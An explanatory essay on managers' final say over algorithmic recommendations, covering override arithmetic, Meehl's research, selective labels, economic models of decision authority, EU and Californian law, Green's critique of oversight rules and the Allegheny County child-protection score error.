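# Managers' final say over algorithmic recommendations: correcting model errors and reversing good advice

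## What it means for a manager to have the final decision

Many organisations use algorithms to rank or score cases such as job applicants, tax returns and reports of child neglect, or to price goods. In most of these organisations, a manager or another member of staff sees the algorithm's recommendation and then makes the final decision. This lets staff correct a faulty recommendation, but also reject a sound one.

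*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, describes how the inspections department of a large American city tried out a list of this kind in February and March 2016. Each inspector received a set of restaurants to visit over about two weeks. Some were the inspector's own choices, and others came from formulas that predicted which restaurants would have health-code violations. The department asked inspectors to work down the list, but they could still skip a restaurant near the top and go to a different one.

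An *algorithmic recommendation* is a score, ranking, price or proposed action that a model produces for a particular case, such as the formula's choice of a restaurant. The inspector has *final decision authority*, the right to decide what happens in a case whatever the algorithm recommends. *Discretion* is the freedom to use one's own judgement within that authority. An employer can narrow it, for instance by listing the only acceptable grounds for skipping a restaurant. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation, such as driving past the chosen restaurant. It is a *correction* if it replaces a wrong recommendation with a better decision, and a *reversal* if it replaces a good recommendation with a worse decision. *Override precision* is the share of overrides that are corrections. The inspector may also have *private information*, relevant facts that are unavailable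 to the algorithm, such as a change of chef last week.

An organisation has to settle what it wants before anyone can count how many overrides were corrections. The department's main aim was to find the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to public health, but Glaeser and colleagues note that it also cared about travel distance and overdue inspections. An inspector who swaps a risky restaurant across the district for a slightly less risky one next door may therefore be making a better decision, even though the choice is a worse prediction of risk.

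How much a manager must do to override an algorithm depends on what happens if she does nothing. When the algorithm only advises, its output has no effect until someone acts; a hiring score, for example, changes nothing until somebody invites or rejects the applicant. Other systems act unless a person intervenes. A partly self-driving car keeps going until the driver takes the wheel, and a stock system might send its nightly order unless the shop manager changes it first. The driver and the shop manager still have the final decision, but if they aren't paying attention, the system's choice stands. Under full automation, the algorithm decides alone, and people can at most change its rules for later cases. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) call a fully automated system "replacement AI" and distinguish it from systems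 that support a person who keeps the right to decide.

Having the right to decide is also different from using it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They found that overload and urgency, among other conditions, increase a subordinate's real authority, because a superior with no time to examine a proposal tends to approve it. The same reasoning applies when the recommendations come from an algorithm and a manager has 200 scores to clear by noon. If she accepts every one unread, she has formal authority but no real influence, and her employer could remove her without changing any decision. Her employer couldn't tell this from the acceptance rate alone, though, because a manager who studied every file and agreed with the model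 each time would have the same rate.

Athey and colleagues add a reason why a manager's real influence may fade as models improve. In their theoretical model, a person chooses how much effort to spend on finding the best option, knowing that the AI may find a good one anyway. Let q be the chance that the AI finds a good option, and β the share of the person's own benefit that the AI's choice would deliver. Under the simplest version of their assumptions, a person with final authority puts in effort of 1 − qβ. With β at 0.8, effort falls from 0.6 to 0.28 as q rises from 0.5 to 0.9. They warn that people may "fall asleep at the wheel". The size of the drop depends on how burdensome effort is, but the result suggests that managers may become less vigilant as the software improves.

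### When overrides pay

A manager with real insight can still reduce the number of correct decisions by overriding a model. In an invented example, a model makes yes-or-no recommendations in 1,000 cases and is right in 900 of them. A manager overrides 200 of the recommendations. Sixty of her overrides are corrections and 140 are reversals, so the number of correct decisions falls from 900 to 820.

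Her override precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%. If she had picked the 200 cases at random, it would have been about 10%, the model's error rate. She is three times as good as chance at spotting errors, but her overrides still do more harm than good. When all mistakes are equally bad, each correction adds one right decision and each reversal of good advice removes one, so overrides help only if precision exceeds 50%.

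Mistakes often differ in cost. Let E be the cost of a model error that goes uncorrected, and R the cost of a reversal. If p is override precision, the average override saves pE and loses (1 − p)R. Overrides therefore pay when pE is greater than (1 − p)R, which rearranges to:

p > R / (E + R)

With E = 5 and R = 1, the threshold drops to one in six. The same manager with the same 200 overrides now saves 60 × 5 = 300 and loses 140 × 1 = 140, a net gain of 160. Her judgement is the same in both calculations, so anyone who calls a set of overrides good or bad is assuming something about the stakes, even if they don't say so.

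The risk of an override also tends to depend on its direction. Suppose that missing a dangerous kitchen is five times as bad as a wasted visit. An inspector who adds a restaurant that the model would have left alone risks a wasted visit for the chance of finding a danger, and she breaks even if she is right one time in six. If she drops a restaurant that the model flagged, she risks missing a danger to save a visit, and she needs to be right five times in six. If her time is fixed, adding one restaurant usually means dropping another, so she has to compare the two.

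The precision of a manager's overrides also depends on the model's accuracy. The manager in the example overrode 60% of the wrong recommendations (60 of 100) and about 16% of the right ones (140 of 900). If a better model were right in 950 of the 1,000 cases and she overrode at the same rates, she would make 30 corrections and about 148 reversals. Her precision would fall from 30% to about 17%, because there would be half as many wrong recommendations to correct and slightly more right ones to reverse. Even if each correction gained five times as much as each reversal lost, the net gain would shrink from 160 to about 2.

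To hold her ground she has to become more selective. The useful measure is how many times likelier she is to override a wrong recommendation than a right one. In the example that ratio is just under four. The ratio at which overrides break even is the model's right answers divided by its wrong ones, multiplied by R/E:

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Break-even ratio, equal stakes | Break-even ratio, E = 5 and R = 1 |
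|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 50 | 19 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 10 | 99 | 19.8 |

The table does not show whether a better model's remaining errors are easier or harder to notice. If the upgrade removes errors that any manager would have caught, the manager's task becomes harder than it appears from these figures. But if most of the remaining errors result from facts missing from the data, a manager who knows those facts may catch a larger share of the errors than before.

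Overrides can have high precision and still add little value. A manager who overrides the model once a year, and is right, has a precision of 100% but leaves nearly all of the model's errors in place.

### Statistical rules and the broken leg

The oldest evidence on how likely managers are to clear these thresholds comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts about a person made by an expert's judgment with forecasts made by applying a fixed rule to the facts. About 20 studies had compared the two methods by then, and in Meehl's reading the rule nearly always did at least as well.

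In an early comparison from 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin examined how well college counsellors and an equation predicted students' grades. The equation used only an aptitude test score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an eight-page form about the student's life and a personal interview. They predicted female students' grades about as well as the equation did, and male students' grades less well. The additional information, which closely resembles the private information that managers appeal to, gave the counsellors no advantage.

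Later research covered more studies and found much the same result. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported on 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted the rule or the expert as better only if the difference was noticeable, roughly that between 50% and 60% of forecasts correct. The rule was better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was better in 8. In most of the studies, the experts had all the rule's information and more. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature among the eight exceptions, such as a field or a type of expert, and found none.

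These studies mostly compare an expert's predictions with a rule's. They do not measure how well experts do when they can see the rule's answer and override it. Nearly half of the studies ended in a rough tie, so a combination might do better than either alone. But Grove and Meehl dismissed the reply that professionals simply "use both". If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must either admit him or reject him, and if the committee follows its own view, it has overridden the equation.

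Meehl allowed for an exception, which is still named after his example of a broken leg. In the example, a formula reliably predicts whether a certain man will go to the cinema this week, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have influenced it, so any sensible person would set its forecast aside.

The arithmetic of the previous example explains why the broken leg is so persuasive and why it is a poor model for everyday overrides. If the formula is right nine times in ten and the stakes are equal, a new fact justifies an override only when it is more than nine times as common in cases where the formula is wrong as in cases where it is right. A broken leg easily meets that standard, but an impression that an applicant "seemed keen" probably does not. Telling facts that come up often can be added to the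 formula, as Grove and Meehl suggest doing with the information experts claim to rely on, which leaves individual overrides for facts that are both rare and close to decisive.

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl accepted that some outside facts justify an exception, but doubted that experts recognise them reliably. In the research they reviewed, experts who were free to depart from a rule saw too many exceptions, and their harmful changes outnumbered their helpful ones, which means override precision was below 50%. This finding may not hold for a shop manager who can see that the freezer has failed, because it comes from clinical forecasts, where outside facts are seldom as obvious as a plaster cast.

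### Missing outcomes

All of these calculations depend on being able to tell a correction from a reversal, but the decision itself often prevents anyone from finding out which it was. The lists in the American city named 1,042 restaurants, and inspectors visited 361 of them, so the rest have no inspection results. Results that people see only for the cases somebody acted on are *selectively observed outcomes*, and statisticians call the difficulty they create the "selective labels" problem.

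The problem also arises outside restaurants. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court never learns whether he would have committed a new offence if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes a similar case in child welfare, where some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for the reports that staff chose to investigate. A shop that changes an algorithm's proposed price sees its sales at the new price, but not what it would have sold that day at the proposed one.

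In a second invented example, an inspector overrides the model 200 times. In 80 of these overrides, she visits a restaurant that the model would have left alone, and she finds serious violations in 24. In the other 120, she skips a restaurant that the model flagged. If none of the skipped restaurants had serious violations, she made 144 corrections and her precision is 72%. If all of them did, she made only 24 and her precision is 12%. Her records are consistent with both figures, and the break-even point for equal stakes lies between them.

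The gap affects the algorithm too, because a model trained on past inspections learns only about the restaurants that inspectors picked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem with two probabilities. The organisation wants P(Y=1|X), the chance of a violation (Y=1) given what the records show (X). Its data yield P(Y=1|X, D=1), the chance of a violation given the same records and an inspector's decision to visit (D=1). If inspectors avoided certain restaurants for good reasons they never recorded, the model may overrate the risk at those restaurants, and no inspection result will reveal the mistake.

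One remedy is to assume that skipped and inspected restaurants with the same records are alike, and to estimate the missing results from the inspected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives single estimates under a similar assumption, provided that similar cases also have some chance of either decision. Where the decision-maker saw more than the records contain, the paper can only narrow the possible answers. The assumption fails, for example, when an inspector skips a restaurant because she watched its owner replace the faulty refrigerator last week, which is the kind of override that final decision authority is supposed to allow. Researchers who study bail have partly addressed this problem by comparing judges who differ in how readily they release defendants.

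## Why organisations leave the final decision with a manager

### How common the arrangement is

The most direct evidence comes from restaurant inspection. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments for the 2024 version of their article. Some had run pilots that used data to decide which restaurants to visit first, and all 55 left inspectors considerable authority over that decision.

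Glaeser and colleagues contacted departments in the 100 largest American cities to ask how they set priorities, whether they used data, and how much inspectors' discretion mattered. Their 2022 draft describes 29 departments, which covered 37 cities. More than 70% of these departments rated discretion 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Seven of the 29 used some kind of data-driven formula, and all seven let inspectors decide what to do with it.

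Surveys of employers cover many more jobs. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of them said that their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition includes software that only records working hours, so these figures don't show how often managers receive recommendations or may overrule them.

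EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, concluded that most current tools assist managers rather than fully automate their decisions. It also showed that estimates of how widely algorithmic management is used depend on what surveys ask. In one 2024 survey, it affected 42.3% of EU workers, while in another from the same year, 14.5% of firms used it. The figures differ partly because one survey counted workers and the other counted firms.

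Managers who use the tools tend to feel that they have more freedom. In the OECD survey, 60% said that the software had improved their decisions, and greater autonomy was one of the reasons. One would expect this if the software mostly gives advice, although managers may not be the best judges of their own decisions.

### The reasons, and what each one assumes

The inspection departments most often argued that inspectors know things about restaurants that a formula leaves out. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues about restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier around the start of the season and may then fall behind on hygiene. Others said that inspectors know from experience which businesses often break the rules.

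This argument assumes that inspectors have private information and use it selectively enough to make more good overrides than bad ones. The first assumption is doubtful in the departments' own examples. The baseball calendar is public, and a programmer could add it to the model. Past violations are in files that all 29 departments had, and the simpler of the two formulas in the pilot city used only those files. An inspector who remembers the bad kitchens is recalling information that the formula already gets from complete records. Her advantage is in knowing facts that nobody has written down, such as what a waiter told her last week.

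Departments also said that inspectors have to balance several goals. They mentioned travel most often, and one department described choosing high-violating restaurants within a single area, which it called "clustering". Another said that the same temperature problem is more serious at a small hamburger restaurant, where food may sit out all day, than at a fast-food chain, where it sits out for 15 to 20 minutes.

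An organisation that relies on this argument assumes that its model leaves out a goal, that adding the goal would be impractical, and that staff will weigh it as their employer would. Travel is a weak example because route-planning software handles distance easily. The argument is stronger for goals that nobody has managed to express in numbers, but an inspector and her employer can disagree about those goals without either noticing.

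Another reason is that a manager can catch rare but serious model errors. If a stock system orders 10,000 loaves for a village shop, the manager needs no special skill to see the mistake, and correcting it saves a lot of money. This works only if she checks the orders. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 orders, she will usually have seen hundreds of good ones in a row, and she may stop checking. Subtle errors, such as a score calculated from another applicant's file, are also much easier to miss than an absurdly large order.

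Organisations also want someone to answer for the result. In the OECD survey, managers' most common concern was unclear accountability for wrong decisions (28%), just ahead of being unable to follow the software's logic. A rejected applicant can question a named manager. But the manager can fairly take responsibility only if she could have decided otherwise, which is mostly not possible when she has no time to read the files.

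Letting staff keep the final decision may also make them more willing to accept the software. Among firms without these tools, staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting them in five of the six OECD countries. In forecasting experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts. Two of the departments Glaeser and colleagues interviewed also said that discretion protects inspectors from burnout.

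This reasoning assumes that people who are allowed to ignore a tool will still use it. At one department, few inspectors objected to the algorithm, and just 6% called it not useful, but 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used its recommendations and only four used them every week.

*Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* draws on the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon to argue that choosing can have value apart from its results. On this view, employers have a reason to keep interviewing applicants even if an algorithm predicts performance better. Someone who accepts this can want managers to make the final decision even while believing that the software chooses better. How much accuracy an employer should give up for this is an open question, especially when the less accurate choice means rejecting an applicant who would have done the job well.

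### Why an employer might want a worse algorithm

Athey and colleagues start from the fact that a manager has to gather information, and that her willingness to make the effort depends on who makes the final decision. Most of the other arguments here assume she already has the information.

In one model, an employer gives the final decision to either a person or an AI. One option is best for the employer, another is best for the person, and a third is bad for both. There is also a neutral option, such as leaving a job unfilled. At first, nobody can tell the first three options apart, and a blind guess is worse than doing nothing.

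After the employer assigns the final decision to the person or the AI, the person chooses her effort, e, which is the chance that she learns what the options are worth. As before, q is the AI's chance of success, which here means finding the employer's favourite option, and β is the share of the person's own benefit that she would get from the AI's choice. Whichever of the two lacks the final decision reports its findings, and the other then chooses.

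The person and the employer want slightly different things. If she picks her own favourite, the employer gets a share α of the best possible result. Setting the employer's best result at 1, its expected payoff is:

Person decides: eα + (1 − e)q

AI decides: q + (1 − q)eα

When a manager has the final decision, she picks her favourite option if she has found it and otherwise takes the AI's suggestion. When the AI decides, her findings matter only if the AI has found nothing, so she has less reason to investigate. In a simple model, she finds her favourite with probability e, at an effort cost of e²/2, and the AI finds its own with probability q. If her favourite is worth 1 to her and the AI's suggestion is worth a smaller amount β, she chooses e = 1 − qβ when she has the final decision, but only e = 1 − q when the AI has it.

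The table applies these formulas to an invented case with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5.

| Chance that the AI finds the employer's best option (q) | Effort if the person decides | Employer's payoff | Effort if the AI decides | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
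| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

When the AI's quality, q, is 0.5, the employer does better if the person decides, even though only the AI would always choose in the employer's interest. Having authority makes the person work harder, and the extra information this produces outweighs the harm from an occasional self-serving choice. This stops being true as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that giving the AI the decision is always best once q is at least α.

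The table also shows that a better AI can leave the employer worse off. If the person decides, raising q from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the payoff from 0.83 to 0.80, because she investigates less and the AI isn't yet good enough to make up for it. In this example, the employer would be better off with no AI until q gets close to 0.9.

Athey and colleagues call a system "unreliable AI" if an employer deliberately makes it less capable so that people keep investigating even though the AI has the final decision. An "antagonistic AI" leaves the decision with the person but makes suggestions she particularly dislikes, so she works harder to avoid having to fall back on them. These cases arise only if people's effort depends strongly on the quality of the software. If it depends only weakly, improving the software is worthwhile and the person can keep the final decision. Athey and colleagues call this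 arrangement "augmentation AI".

The model favours the manager by assuming that she never misreads the evidence. If her investigation succeeds, she knows what each option is worth to her, and she goes against the employer's interest only because her own interest differs. The model therefore excludes the sincere but mistaken overrides that Meehl and his colleagues found in clinical forecasting. If such mistakes are common, the case for leaving her in charge is weaker than it appears from the table. The model also favours her by assuming a simple form for the burden of effort, which implies that she would always find the answer if she had no AI.

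### Where the law requires a person

The law gives some employers less choice. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when someone has explicitly consented, but even then they can ask for a human to intervene. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restricted "solely" automated decisions in this way.

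An employer can often avoid the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions (Article 22) by having a manager make the final decision. This gives it a legal reason to keep the manager's role, whether or not the manager improves the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

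The EU's AI Act also regulates how companies build the software. Under Article 14, providers must design "high-risk" systems, which include many tools for hiring and evaluating staff, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or override its output. The article does not generally require a human to make each decision.

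The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The EU's Platform Work Directive is stricter, but it covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The staff who oversee the platform's algorithms must have the training and authority to override them, and the directive protects those staff from dismissal for doing so. Member states must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

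Members of the European Parliament voted 451 to 45 to adopt *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. They want the law to cover all workers and insist that only humans should take decisions affecting them, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms call for new European directive governing algorithmic management*. The resolution is a request and does not itself change employers' duties.

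California's legislature passed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, at the end of its 2026 session and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and would add duties for those that rely primarily on one. If the system was the primary evaluator, a human would have to review and corroborate the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even harmless tools.

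### More than a signature

An employer can nominally comply with a rule against "solely" automated decisions by telling someone to click "approve". Regulators have tried to close this loophole. The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

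None of the documents Green examined defines meaningful involvement precisely, but he found three common elements. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information herself instead of depending on the algorithm's answer. A manager who sees only a score, or who would have to explain herself to a hostile boss every time she rejected one, does not meet these requirements.

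Some of the guidance goes further and treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a poor test when the model is accurate. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer feels she must disagree with it in 100 of the 1,000 to prove she is involved. The model made only 50 errors, so even if she finds every one, she must also reverse 50 good recommendations. If she misses some of the errors, she must reverse even more good recommendations to reach 100 disagreements.

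An employer could learn more by adding some recommendations it knows are wrong to a manager's queue and counting how many she catches. It could also check how long she spends on each file and whether she looks at anything other than the score.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green thinks that even well-written rules of this kind wrongly assume that people can supervise algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

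Part of Green's evidence concerns "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine. People miss problems that the system failed to flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Explaining the algorithm's output doesn't reliably help either. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. People also reject good advice. Green therefore doubts that giving them more freedom to override would solve the problem.

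He adds that it is unreasonable to ask staff to find an algorithm's mistakes when the agency usually bought it because it predicts better than they do. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one from scratch, particularly if the reviewer can't see how the algorithm produced it.

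Green's second complaint is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged the tool's flaws but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because there is no reason to show a judge a score that can't change the sentence, and if the score can change it, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

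Oversight can also shift blame onto the staff who use an algorithm. After police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more carefully, but he holds the people who bought and sold the system more responsible.

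Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting the algorithm decide alone. A government agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all, since he thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be banned however accurate the technology becomes. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could play the main role in a decision that needs little judgement, but if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it.

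For the cases in between, Green would keep human decision-making as the default and add the algorithm only if research shows it helps. Researchers would test the combination in a laboratory, first with ordinary volunteers and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would publish the results and its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the tool, including any racial disparities in their overrides.

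The best reply to Green is that average results may not hold in a particular workplace. Some of his evidence comes from simulated cases, in which participants read a file about a stranger and lack the private information that real managers are mainly supposed to add. The laboratory tests he proposes would have the same weakness. They might lead an organisation to reject a combination of manager and algorithm that works well in an office where staff can make a phone call or check another database.

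A reviewer who corrects a few disastrous mistakes and otherwise leaves the algorithm alone can improve on it, even if she would do badly in a general test of prediction. Green says agencies should fix or abandon an algorithm they wouldn't trust without many overrides. This seems too strict if the staff are good at spotting the algorithm's particular faults and the alternative is unaided human judgement.

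This reply defends some uses of human oversight, but not laws that assume it works everywhere. It also doesn't answer part of Green's case, because a reviewer who corrects every wrong prediction still can't fix a system whose purpose is unjust. But Green himself cites a counterexample to his doubts about whether staff can catch an algorithm's errors. An evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff had overridden many of its mistakes.

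## A child-protection hotline whose risk scores were sometimes wrong

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. For each report, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. The county doesn't have the staff to investigate every report. If a worker rejects a report that should have been investigated, a child may stay in danger, but an unnecessary investigation burdens a family and can stigmatize it.

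In August 2016, the county began showing its workers a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool used government records about everyone involved, such as records of benefits, criminal cases, mental health treatment and earlier contact with child services. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would place the child outside the home, and another estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score across both models and all children in the report.

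Workers had the final say on most reports. When a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Despite the name, a worker could decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval. Some allegations, such as sexual abuse, required an investigation whatever the score, and researchers left these out of their analysis.

### The fault

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had often calculated scores from the wrong data. Database queries were returning zeros in place of real figures, so a score might not reflect a family's earlier contact with child services. Nobody had known about the problem until then, so the workers had received no warning.

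De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault in the hotline's scores to test whether people catch a model's errors. They compared the score workers saw with one recalculated from the right data. A "correct" score here means one the model calculated from the right data, which may still be a poor prediction.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a longer analysis in 2022, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, of 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. Workers saw the correct score in only 2,458 reports (22%). The score was too low in 5,836 (53%) and too high in 2,652 (24%). Many of the errors were small, but because of the fault, 1,958 of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag (69%) did not have one. Only 41 reports had a flag that they should not have had.

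Researchers could treat the fault as a natural experiment because it accidentally gave trained workers false scores about real families, which no agency could ethically do on purpose. Suppose two reports both show a score of 12, but one should show 18. A worker who relies only on the score will treat them alike. If workers investigate the family whose score is too low more often, they must be using other information.

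However, Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the errors from the characteristics of a case, perhaps because wrongly recording a figure as zero makes no difference for a family whose real figure is zero. Families with wrong scores may therefore have differed from other families in ways that also affected workers' decisions.

### What the workers did

Workers often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. Workers investigated reports that should have had a flag about as often even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

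They seem to have chosen well. More than half of the underrated families that the county investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same score band.

Fogliato and colleagues then compared reports with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right, which would raise an even chance of investigation to about 63%. This is surprising, because a score that is too low should, if anything, make an investigation less likely. The most likely explanation is that families with scores that were too low faced a higher risk than others with the same correct score. They were also more likely to receive services or have a closed case reopened. This weakens the natural experiment as a measure of the score's influence,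 but the experiment is still good evidence that workers didn't take a low score as proof of safety.

Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they declined to investigate 43% of reports with a mistaken flag, only somewhat more than the 34% for all flagged reports. In the later analysis, Fogliato and colleagues found that the 41 reports with mistaken flags seemed more likely than similar reports to be investigated, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. They treated this only as a hint that the flag had swayed people, because there were so few cases.

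They also compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the same number of reports, choosing those with the highest displayed scores.

| Share of reports investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
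| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points when workers decided and would have been 15 if the tool had decided alone. The gap between neighbourhoods would have grown from 1 point to 11. Workers responded to the score in much the same way regardless of the child's race, so the smaller gaps came from the other factors they considered.

The figures for the tool alone use the faulty scores, so a repaired tool might have produced different gaps. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study of the same hotline that also found a smaller racial gap for workers (9%) than for the tool alone (20%). A smaller gap doesn't by itself mean better decisions, since the quality of the decisions depends on which children workers added or left out.

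### Whether anyone noticed an error

Besides seeing the score, the workers knew what the caller had alleged and could open the same government records that the tool was supposed to use. When the tool counted a family's past cases as zero, a worker could look up the real history. Many had also done the job before 2016 and were used to interpreting the records without a score.

The screen did not show how the tool had calculated a score. Fogliato and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hurt. A worker who saw "previous cases: 0" next to a family she knew well might have discovered the fault, but she might also have trusted the summary and not opened the file.

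Workers could have avoided the tool's errors without detecting any of them. If a worker ignores the score and judges the case from the file, her decisions will probably match the correct score better than the faulty one on her screen, because the correct score comes from that same file. To an outside researcher, she will look good at catching mistakes.

The workers made some use of the tool. After its launch, they investigated 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the others, down from 61%. There had been no similar shift between 2015 and the first half of 2016. But they investigated reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. This may be partly because most of the reports with missing flags still had fairly high scores. Fogliato and colleagues also suggest that the tool may have made workers pay more attention to family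 history in general.

Evidence from other places suggests that staff often give scores little weight. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a technical problem let child-protection teams see scores only in the morning. When teams could see the scores, they investigated slightly fewer low-risk reports, though this effect faded over time, and their decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores.

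Lee and colleagues ran a cleaner test in college admissions, randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models would supply the score that admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet seeing the more favourable score made little difference to who got in. People who barely respond to a score are protected from its mistakes but also gain little when it is right.

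### Whether the children were better off

Agreement with the correct score is a weak measure of a good decision. The county later dropped the model that predicted further reports. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department, explains that a high score from that model did not necessarily indicate serious abuse or neglect. Since the tool displayed the higher of its two estimates, some of the "correct" scores that workers matched were high only because another report was likely.

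The result for flags depends heavily on the choice of measure. Workers screened out about 23% of the reports that deserved a flag, or roughly 205 of the 891 that actually had one. If the correct score is treated as the truth, override precision was at most 17%, even assuming workers also rejected all 41 mistaken flags. That is well below the break-even point for equal stakes. But the score did not include what the caller had said, so a worker might have had a good reason to reject a correctly calculated flag. The data don't show how often that happened.

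The services that families received are better evidence, but the same agency decided who received them, and the figures leave out any child whom workers wrongly decided not to investigate.

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) avoided much of this problem by using hospital records. They ran a randomised trial with 4,681 reports in another American county, where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

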